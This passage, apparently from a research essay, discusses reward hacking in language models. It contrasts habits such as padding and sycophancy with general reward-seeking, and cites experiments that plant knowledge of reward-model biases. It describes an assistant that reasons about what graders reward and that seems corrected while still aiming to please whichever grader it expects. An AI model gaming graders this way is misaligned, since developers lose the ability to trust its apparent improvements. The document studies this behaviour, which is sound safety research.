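A reward model for chat applies much the same criteria to every prompt. If it scores long answers higher, padding works on nearly every prompt, so training reinforces it throughout. In the invented example, padding would start ahead, as a habit does, and also apply as widely as the general strategy. A model gains little by working out what a grader rewards if the answer is always length. But graders of programming tasks check different things each time, and the files a model can read often contain clues about those checks. Højmark and colleagues likewise suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users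 in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its automatically graded training.

Sycophancy is closer to reward-seeking than padding is, because a sycophantic model has to work out what a particular person wants to hear. But that person is usually the user. In chat, the user and the rater want nearly the same things, and when developers train on thumbs-up reactions, the user is the rater, so we can't tell from ordinary sycophancy which one a model is trying to please. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish these two aims. One copy of an assistant could learn from documents that reward models prefer short answers while users prefer long ones, and another could learn the reverse.

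Planting knowledge in a model, as Marks and colleagues did in their experiment, may matter less for future assistants than it did in 2025. Researchers have published a lot about real reward models' bias toward length, confidence and agreement, and newer models' pretraining data presumably includes much of it. This knowledge is more scattered than 52 invented errors from a single fictional study, and no experiment described here tested whether it is enough to turn separate exploits into a general rule.

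If learning many small exploits is enough to make an assistant pursue reward in general, correcting a reward model could have misleading results. An assistant that pads its answers only out of habit will keep doing so until further training removes the habit, though that training may also teach it a correlated exploit. A reward-seeking assistant that learned from its training documents that graders now prefer short answers could shorten its answers at once. Its developers would see the improvement they wanted, but the assistant would still be trying to please whichever grader it expected, and could return to long answers wherever it expected a grader that preferred them.
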